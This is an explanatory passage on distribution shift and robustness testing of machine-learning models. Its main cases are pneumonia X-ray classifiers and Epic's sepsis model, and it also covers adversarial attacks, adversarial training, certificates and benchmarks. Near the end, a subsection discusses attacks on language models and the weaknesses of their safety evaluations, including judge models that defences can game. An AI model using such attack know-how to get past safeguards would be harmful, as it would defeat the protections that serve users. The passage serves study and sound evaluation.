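A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. Statisticians can describe a distribution of images x and labels y by how often each image occurs, P(x), and how likely each label is for a given image, P(y|x). They can also describe it by how common each label is, P(y), and how likely each image is for a given label, P(x|y).

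- *Covariate shift* changes P(x) and leaves P(y|x) alone. The third hospital has older patients or another make of scanner, but a given image still means the same thing.
- *Label shift* changes P(y) and leaves P(x|y) alone. Pneumonia is more common in winter, but it looks the same on an X-ray.
- *Concept shift* changes P(y|x). One hospital counts an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentions pneumonia as a possibility, and another only if the radiologist is confident.

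Label shift can make a model much less useful while its accuracy stays high. Suppose a third of the patients in a test set have pneumonia, and a classifier detects 90% of them and correctly clears 93% of the others, for an accuracy of 92%. About 87% of its alarms are then correct. At a clinic where 1% of patients have pneumonia, the same classifier would produce nine correct alarms and about 69 false ones per 1,000 X-rays. Only about one alarm in nine would be correct, although accuracy would rise to 93%.

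The clinic could correct for this by moving the cutoff once it knew how common pneumonia was. The team can detect covariate shift without labels by comparing the images, though any difference they find may be harmless. To find concept shift, someone has to label new cases.

### Which tests to run

| Test | What changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospitals | Season, treatments, new equipment | Lasting local habits |
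| Another hospital | Scanners, staff, mix of patients, labelling | Habits that hospitals in the country share |
| Another country | Also who seeks care and which diseases circulate | Medical practice that is the same everywhere |
| Silent use on live patients | Data arrive late, incomplete and in real time | How staff react to the output |
| Use in care | Staff act on the output | Whether patients would have done as well without it, unless there is a comparison group |

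The order is only approximate. Data from a neighbouring hospital with the same scanners may be an easier test than data from the team's own hospital a year after it replaced its scanners.

Health researchers long stayed near the top of this table. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019) reviewed over 300 papers and found that about 19% of those on health used more than one dataset, compared with 83% in computer vision and 66% in language processing. Even the papers that used several datasets may not have validated a model externally, because a team can train a separate model on each dataset.

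### Pneumonia detection at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give a real example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and from both together, and kept a third collection, from Indiana University's hospital network, for external testing. The three collections contained 158,323 X-rays in total.

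| Training data | AUC on new patients from the same source | AUC at the other training hospital | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai) | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH) | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Pooling the data appeared to improve the model greatly, mostly because the model could tell the hospitals apart. The pooled model's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the single-source models. Mount Sinai's X-rays were positive in 34.2% of cases and the NIH's in 1.2%, so over 90% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from the NIH. A program that ignored the image and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reached an AUC of 0.861.

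To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 at Indiana. When its prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC was 0.641. The internal rise is clear. The decline at Indiana is less certain, because Indiana had only 39 positive X-rays and the confidence intervals of its two scores overlap. For the same reason, the lack of a significant drop at Indiana for the single-source models is only weak evidence that they generalise.

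All three kinds of shift probably occurred here. Most of Mount Sinai's images were taken with portable machines at inpatients' bedsides, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling program also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned the disease as a possibility.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not what researchers want the model to detect. The hospital was a shortcut in the pooled data, as were the markers in the COVID-19 images. Zech and colleagues trained another network that identified X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai with over 99.9% accuracy. Metal tokens in the corner of the image helped, but the network could identify NIH images from most small regions alone, so covering the tokens would not have removed the shortcut.

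Shortcuts exist within a single hospital too. A network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in scanners only when they looked through the images afterwards.

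Some models that rely on shortcuts would still pass an external test. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube. A model that relies on the tube to identify the condition might do well at every hospital where it is tested and still miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

*Underspecification* is the related problem that the data do not determine which of many equally good models training will find. Suppose a = 1 when an X-ray shows a cloudy lung, b = 1 when it shows a bedside marker, and a and b agree on every image from the two hospitals. Models that score each image as wa + (1 − w)b give the same scores for every weight w between 0 and 1, so no test on those images can distinguish them. At a hospital without bedside markers, b is always 0, and a patient with a cloudy lung scores w. If the cutoff is 0.5, a model with w = 0.6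 detects every case and one with w = 0.4 detects none. Which model training produces may depend on the random seed.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed this with real networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the usual ImageNet test but differed much more on pixelated images. Networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also varied more on photographs from a type of camera not used in the training data. The pneumonia team should therefore train several copies and test each at the outside hospital, since one copy's success there may be luck. If the team then picks the copy that did best, it needs to test that copy at another hospital to get an unbiased score.

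### Alzheimer's models and drug trials

A model can fail to generalise even when its published results are reproducible. In *Machine-learning models for Alzheimer's disease diagnosis using neuroimaging data*, Akhavan Aghdam, Bozdag and Saeed (2025) tested the reproducibility and generalisability of three open-source models that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people using brain scans. They first repeated the published experiments, then trained and tested each model on every combination of two public datasets, ADNI and OASIS.

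| Accuracy (%) | Jain and colleagues | Mehmood and colleagues | Tomassini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 99.1 | 98.7 | 86 |
| Repeated | 98.0 | 74.2 | 58 |
| Trained on ADNI, tested on OASIS | 66.9 | 78.3 | 50 |
| Trained on OASIS, tested on ADNI | 68.0 | 64.0 | 48 |
| Trained and tested on OASIS | 95.8 | 71.7 | 49 |

Akhavan Aghdam and colleagues see potential for clinical use in the first model because it was so reproducible. That assessment is generous, since the model gets a third of cases wrong when the scans come from another collection. The model classifies two-dimensional slices of a scan. If slices of the same brain had gone into both the training and test sets, we would also expect near-perfect scores within each collection and poor scores across them. Mehmood's model did no worse on OASIS than on ADNI, but its score on ADNI was lower than the first model's to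 begin with. The failed repeat of Tomassini's model is harder to interpret, because the results table attributes it to both collections together and the text attributes it to ADNI alone.

The gap can be just as large between clinical trials, even though they collect data much more uniformly than hospitals do. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs in several international trials. Their models were accurate within the trial that supplied the training data but no better than chance in the others. Training on all trials but one did not improve predictions for the one left out. Either the models had learned quirks of each trial, or different factors predict recovery in different groups of patients.

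### Training for unfamiliar data

More varied training data does not always solve the problem, as the pooled pneumonia model and the drug trials show. Variety helps most when the source of an image does not help predict its label. The pneumonia team could achieve this by sampling its two hospitals so that the disease is equally common in both, though this would leave some images out.

*Domain generalisation* methods make use of the fact that the training data come from several known sources. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. Many of these methods minimise

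average error + λ × (difference between sources),

where the difference might be how well a second network can guess the hospital from the first network's internal calculations, and λ sets how much that counts. The penalty discourages the model from using cues that identify the hospital. It can also remove useful information if patients at one hospital really are sicker.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared such methods on seven image datasets, tuning each with the same effort. None beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than about a point. They also objected that researchers often did not specify how to choose hyperparameters, which leaves room to use data from the supposedly unseen source. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) got similarly disappointing results with *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications,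 including tumour detection across hospitals. Some later methods have done better. Cha and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, averaged a network's parameters over many points in training and reported a mean gain of 1.6 points on five benchmarks. This gain is useful but small compared with the losses at Indiana or between ADNI and OASIS.

Large pretrained models have brought bigger gains. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model called CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. It matched a standard network on ImageNet without using ImageNet's training images, and lost much less accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied how such models are trained and attributed the benefit mainly to the diversity of the images. CLIP may have done well on sketches because its training data included many of them, so its success doesn't prove that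 it can handle unfamiliar images. The contamination problem also arises when someone adapts a large model to X-rays, because they need to know which hospitals' images it was trained on, and that information may not be public.

### A sepsis model in use at hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, developed a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. It built the first version from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of it at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External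 Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a cutoff within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were correct.

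Much of the gap came from a different definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by flagging sepsis that a doctor had already spotted, much as the pneumonia classifier could by using an antibiotic order. Singh's team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. He accepts that Epic had not miscalculated, so the fall to 0.63 does not measure how much performance the model lost by moving to Michigan.

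Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low cutoff, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital should do first. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whose treatment was late (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The point about the cutoff is weak because AUC does not depend on a cutoff, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. The point about tuning was better, and the next version of the model supported it.

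Other hospitals got very different results, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the first version (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). A model with modest discrimination may still be useful if staff respond well to it. In Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic cites an independent study at MetroHealth in Cleveland in which patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes when the warning system was on.

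In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train further on their own records. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on organ failure. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned the second version locally.

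| Health system | AUC | Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But Michigan would miss well over 40% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's cutoff. The scores also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients for whom the model had no usable prediction, because they fell ill in the first hour, before a blood count was available. And because all four systems had tuned the model, these figures don't show how well it would work without tuning.

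Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. They trained it on patients from early 2023 and recorded its scores for 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing them to staff. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis they used. The choice of patients affected the AUC even more. Under Sepsis-3, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and such patients are easy to rank as low risk. They may also partly explain the high performance at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical visit was much shorter than at the other two.

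### Local validation and monitoring

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* that no model can be declared valid in general. The sepsis results support them. Each of the four health systems had tens of thousands of encounters, so each AUC is known to within about 0.01, but a prediction of the AUC at a fifth system rests on only four observations. Their mean is 0.87 and their standard deviation 0.046, which gives a 95% prediction interval from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1, if the four are a fair sample of similar institutions. A paper that reports only the average over sites does not show how uncertain the AUC at a new site is.

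A hospital deciding whether to use a model is therefore better off testing it on recent patients of its own than relying on a claim that the model generalises. The hospital can set its own cutoff and use its own definition of the disease. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend this for the sepsis model.

Many hospitals have too few cases to test a model well on their own patients. To estimate the share of pneumonia cases that a classifier detects to within 6 percentage points, a hospital needs about 100 cases. If 1% of its X-rays show pneumonia, it has to label about 10,000 images to find them. Small hospitals may have to pool their results with those of similar hospitals or rely on tests done elsewhere. A model that passes a local test may also be relying on shortcuts, which can work for years and then fail when the hospital changes its scanners.

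The hospital therefore has to keep testing the model after deployment. It can track the mix of scanners and the rate of alarms without labels, and check a random sample of cases by hand. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC weekly and found no decline, though their study lasted less than six months.

Once staff act on a model's output, the records become harder to interpret. A sepsis alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and since Sepsis-3 counts these orders as signs of suspected infection, the alert can make the patient more likely to be recorded as having sepsis. Treatment can also prevent the organ failure, so that a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. Silent testing avoids both problems, but only until the alerts go live. After that, the hospital could pay independent clinicians to review a sample of charts, or withhold alerts for a random group of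 patients, though withholding them is hard to justify if the hospital believes they save lives.

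## Testing whether a model withstands altered inputs

A robustness test alters X-rays with known labels in ways that don't change the correct label, then counts how often the model's output stays correct. Tests at other hospitals use unaltered X-rays. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, define robustness to include noise, distribution shift, corrupted labels and deliberate attacks. No single test covers all of these, so researchers who claim that a model is robust have to specify what it is robust to.

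### Choosing which alterations count

Before testing, the team has to decide which kinds of alteration to consider, how large they may be, and whether they occur by accident or an opponent chooses them. If there is an opponent, security researchers call this description a *threat model*, and it also includes what the opponent knows. In a *white-box* attack, the opponent knows the model's parameters, while in a *black-box* attack, the opponent knows only its outputs.

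Whether an opponent picks the alteration determines what the score means. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to accidental changes as an average. If c is an alteration drawn as often as it occurs in real use, the score is the probability that

f(c(x)) = y.

Against an opponent, the score is the share of images that no allowed alteration can turn into an error. This is the probability that

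f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S,

where δ is the change to the image and S is the set of allowed changes. Suppose each X-ray has 10,000 possible alterations and the classifier errs on exactly one of them. Its average-case accuracy is 99.99% and its worst-case accuracy is 0%.

Researchers usually define S by limiting the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to many. If black is 0 and white is 1, a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image.

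Such a limit is an imperfect stand-in for whether two inputs look the same to a person. Shifting an X-ray sideways by a few pixels makes no medical difference, but it changes pixel values by more than the limit wherever a bright bone borders a dark lung. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the ℓ∞ limit and called for better measures of similarity.

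### Tests with accidental changes

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by altering ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. For each type, they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide the total by the same total for a reference model. The average of the 15 ratios is the *mean corruption error*.

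Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet as their reference, an early deep network that misclassifies 43.5% of the unaltered photographs. ResNet-50, a newer network, misclassifies 23.9%, and its mean corruption error is 76.7% of AlexNet's. To isolate the damage from corruption, they also subtracted each model's error on unaltered photographs before taking the ratios. By that measure, the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet, and they made fewer errors on corrupted photographs because they made fewer errors in general.

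The pneumonia team can't use fog and snow, but it can adapt the design to its own scanners. The levels below are only examples.

| Alteration | How to simulate it | Five levels | When the label stops being valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner noise | Redraw each pixel as if fewer X-ray photons had reached the detector | 80%, 60%, 40%, 25% and 10% of the photons | Faint shadows vanish in the grain |
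| Exposure | Darken or brighten the whole image | 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% | The lungs turn uniformly black or white |
| Cropping | Cut a strip from one edge and rescale | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of the width | The strip contained the diseased part of the lung |

Suppose the new classifier's error rates under the five levels of noise are 9%, 11%, 14%, 20% and 31%, which add up to 85. The older model's are 11%, 13%, 16%, 21% and 29%, which add up to 90. The ratio is 0.94, slightly in favour of the new classifier. But on clean images, the new classifier's error rate is 8% and the older model's is 10%. Subtracting these rates at each level gives sums of 45 and 40 and a ratio of 1.13, so noise does more damage to the new classifier. At the highest noise level, the new classifier also has the higher error rate. A hospital with many portable machines should look at that level instead of the average.

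A radiologist should check a sample of images at every level of alteration, because missing pneumonia that is no longer visible isn't evidence that a classifier lacks robustness. The team should also avoid training on the corruptions used in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, and cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalise to other types. A model trained on all three alterations in the table might do well on them and fail on a fourth.

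This rule can also make a test too severe. Critics quoted in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) object that tests like ImageNet-C treat the corruption in every image as new to the model, even when the model has already processed many images with the same corruption. A hospital's portable machine produces similar noise every day, and a model could adapt to it. A team that intends to recalibrate the classifier for each machine should also do so in the test.

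Hendrycks and Dietterich's second test needs no labels. It alters an image slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding it one pixel at a time, and counts how often the model's prediction changes. A hospital could run this on thousands of unlabelled X-rays. A model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score, so the test is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

### Why small changes add up

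Random noise is a poor guide to what an opponent could do. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If an opponent may change each input by at most ε, the most damaging choice is to raise every input with a positive weight by ε and lower every input with a negative weight by ε. The score then moves by

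ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of ±0.01. Changing every pixel by ε = 0.01, a hundredth of the range from black to white, in the direction that raises the score increases it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. An X-ray that scored 0.8 below the cutoff for pneumonia would then score 0.2 above it.

If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel out. The standard deviation of the change in score is 0.01 × √(10,000 × 0.01²), or 0.01, a hundredth of the worst case. With equal weights and n pixels, the worst case is √n times this standard deviation, so the gap widens as images get larger.

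An attacker can calculate a neural network's *gradient*, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the error. Goodfellow and colleagues' *fast gradient sign method* changes every pixel's value by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of images of handwritten digits. Training the network on images with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, and the error rate was still between 86% and 90%. Training it on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

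Researchers dispute whether linearity explains adversarial examples. The linear explanation assumes that a network's response follows a straight line between an image and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the slope changed along the way, more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The calculation above is still correct for linear models, and the attack works on deep networks, but linearity does not fully explain why.

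### Training against the worst case

*Adversarial training* builds the opponent into the training procedure. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. Mądry and colleagues instead look for

min over θ of the average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The inner maximum is the most damaging allowed change to each image. The outer minimum is the search for parameters that keep even that damage small. In practice, the procedure alternates between the two:

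1. Start from a random allowed change to each image in the batch.
2. Use the gradient to move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit.
4. Repeat the previous two steps, commonly ten times in all.
5. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, then take the next batch.

The search in the first four steps is called *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It makes training much slower. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for each round at nine times that of ordinary training.

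The method protects a model only to the extent that the search finds the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested this by repeating the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The resulting losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the search comes close to the worst change. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate against their strongest attack.

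### Certificates

Attacks can prove that a model fails on some altered inputs, but they can't prove that it is safe. A *certificate* is a proof that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the model's answer. Vidal and Ferry survey methods that obtain such proofs by exact search, and identify scaling to large problems as the main obstacle. Large networks need methods that require less computation. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing one such method, *randomised smoothing*, for changes measured by the ℓ2 norm.

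To smooth the pneumonia classifier, the team makes many copies of an X-ray and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. It runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

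R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand if a flat boundary separates the images that the classifier calls "pneumonia" from the rest. If an X-ray lies a distance d from the boundary, the noise leaves it on the same side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this probability to 0.9 gives d = 1.28σ, which is again 0.64. Real boundaries are curved, but for the same pA and pB, overturning the majority takes at least as large a change as it does with a flat boundary.

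The team can only estimate pA from noisy copies, so the number of copies limits the radius it can certify. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the team can be 99.9% confident that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 at σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius is still only about 1.9.

If every pixel changes equally, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of only 0.0064 per pixel on an image of 100 by 100 pixels, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps. On an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, it covers about a sixth of one step per pixel. A larger σ extends the radius, but the added noise may also hide the faint shadows that indicate pneumonia.

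The certificate also doesn't cover cropping, rotation or a darker exposure when these changes exceed the radius, as they usually will. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and to one X-ray at a time. It guarantees only that the diagnosis is stable, so a wrong diagnosis can also be certified. The useful figure to report is therefore the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to a stated radius.

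### How evaluations mislead

Without a certificate, a model's measured robustness depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. Researchers who test their own defence have little reason to try hard, and some defences disable the usual attacks without removing the weakness. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few grey levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist.

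In 2018 Athalye and colleagues named this phenomenon *obfuscated gradients*. They distinguished three forms, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025): gradients can be shattered, as by the rounding above; they can be random, because the defence alters each input at random; or they can vanish or explode in a long computation. Athalye and colleagues also developed an attack for each form. For rounding, the attacker calculates the gradient as if the rounding were a smooth function. For a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) reports that such attacks, tailored to each defence, circumvented all the defences of this kind that it cites.

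Testers can spot some faulty evaluations without designing a new attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that a robust model should not lose much accuracy when testers switch to a stronger attack. Another check is to raise the limit on how much the attacker may change each image until the attacker could turn every image a uniform grey. If accuracy doesn't collapse, the attack is at fault.

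*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist for testing whether a model withstands altered inputs. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the checklist includes trying several kinds of attack, checking that each has run long enough to converge, and using *adaptive attacks*, which exploit full knowledge of the defence.

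### Standard tests and the current record

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and two teams may design them differently. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combines four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD, the third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a defence's developers cannot weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

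In 49 comparisons with published results, one version of PGD alone found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in 45 cases. Square Attack did so in only 17, but it does not depend on gradients and so can expose defences that hide them. That PGD version was also the most reliable, always coming within 12 percentage points of the best attack's result. The other three attacks each failed badly on some model, and the other PGD version once missed the best result by 89 points. A paper that relies on a single attack may therefore greatly overstate a model's robustness.

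Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) based the public leaderboard *RobustBench* on AutoAttack. In late 2020, the leaderboard listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. Four published defences, two of them from leading conferences, had accuracies below 2% under attack. Mądry and colleagues' method had 44.04%, close to the 46% they had reported.

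Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading results as of July 2026:

| Dataset | Limit on the change | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 was 65.9% in late 2020, so it rose by about nine points in the next four years. The newest entry dates from 2024. (Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, a cost discussed below.)

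All four records come from one method, which Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) describe in *MeanSparse*. It suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. They also designed an adaptive attack on the method and tried it on a smaller network. Under the strongest attack, the method raised accuracy from 51.6% to 55.3%, a smaller gain than the standard PGD test had indicated. The gain seems real but modest, though an outside team would be a better judge.

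AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks with an added front end that blocks gradient attacks. Gradient-free attacks still worked until the researchers combined several of these networks into an ensemble with random behaviour. They estimate that such ensembles reach near-record accuracy under AutoAttack on three datasets but have virtually no accuracy under adaptive attacks.

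Other defences exploit AutoAttack's definition of success by adding dummy classes to the possible answers. The attack stops as soon as it pushes an image into one of these classes. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) points out that such an answer does the defender no harm, so the attack stops before finding a real error. RobustBench's organisers restrict the kinds of model they accept and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. For a new kind of defence, an AutoAttack score is best read as an upper limit on robustness.

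Part of the remaining gap may come from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. They predict from the trend that accuracy will level off near 90% however much computing power is available. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because about a tenth of the images no longer matched their labels. The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but it rests on few people and a very long extrapolation. The researchers estimate that reaching human performance would take 10³⁰ operations, and their best network used about 10²¹.

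### Language models

It is hard even to define which input alterations to allow when testing a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that research on attacks and defences has moved from a narrow, still unsolved problem to wider ones that are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Errors are harder to count in a language model than in the pneumonia classifier. The classifier's errors are wrong labels, but a language model's error may be a harmful answer, and people disagree about what is harmful. Changes to a language model's input also have no natural limit, because a rule such as "never give dangerous instructions" applies to anything a user might write, whereas an altered image must still show the same condition.

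Worst-case inputs are harder to find for text than for images. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a weaker guide. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated searches do. A test that relies on a fixed automated search may therefore make a model look safer than it is.

The results are also hard to measure. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being safe. The evaluation also has to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request would be perfectly safe. Many of the models are closed products that change without notice, which causes the reproducibility problems described earlier.

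Rando and colleagues discuss several replies, including that the field is finally working on real security instead of a toy problem, and that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that the second may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case, where a single successful attack can be enough to cause harm. They recommend that researchers studying real vulnerabilities say so and show the potential damage, and that those with scientific aims choose small, exactly defined problems. The first reply has some force, since a precise answer to an artificial question may be of little use to someone running a chatbot, but laboratories can't compare their defences without a definition of success.

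### Whether tiny worst-case changes matter

Many practitioners consider the ℓ∞ problem artificial. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples, but some said the subject "looks futuristic". A white-box attacker would need to know the pneumonia classifier's parameters and alter files between the scanner and the program. Someone with that much access could replace the image or edit the diagnosis instead. An attacker also has no reason to keep a change invisible if nobody looks at the image.

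Adversarial examples often transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made with one network also fooled another, though less often. An attacker may therefore be able to use a substitute model without access to the real one.

Carlini and colleagues also give a scientific reason for the tests. Small changes to the input can reduce models to guessing even where they are normally more accurate than people, which suggests that they decide in a fundamentally different way from humans. Bartoldson and colleagues' result qualifies this, since some of the attacked images also fool people. But those images account for about 10 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas an ordinary network under attack loses all 95.

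Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. This is convincing for security, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. It is less convincing for accidental changes, such as scanner noise, which is very unlikely to line up with a network's weights. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and still be open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still made a network considerably more stable under ordinary changes.

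For a hospital that controls its own scanners and files, corruption tests are more urgent than worst-case tests. The priorities change if outsiders supply the images and gain from the result, as when an insurer uses the classifier to check claims from clinics. The insurer would need adaptive worst-case tests that include visible alterations as well as tiny ones, because a clinic could crop an image or add a marker and need not stay within an ℓ∞ limit chosen by researchers.

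## Explaining a model and checking the explanation

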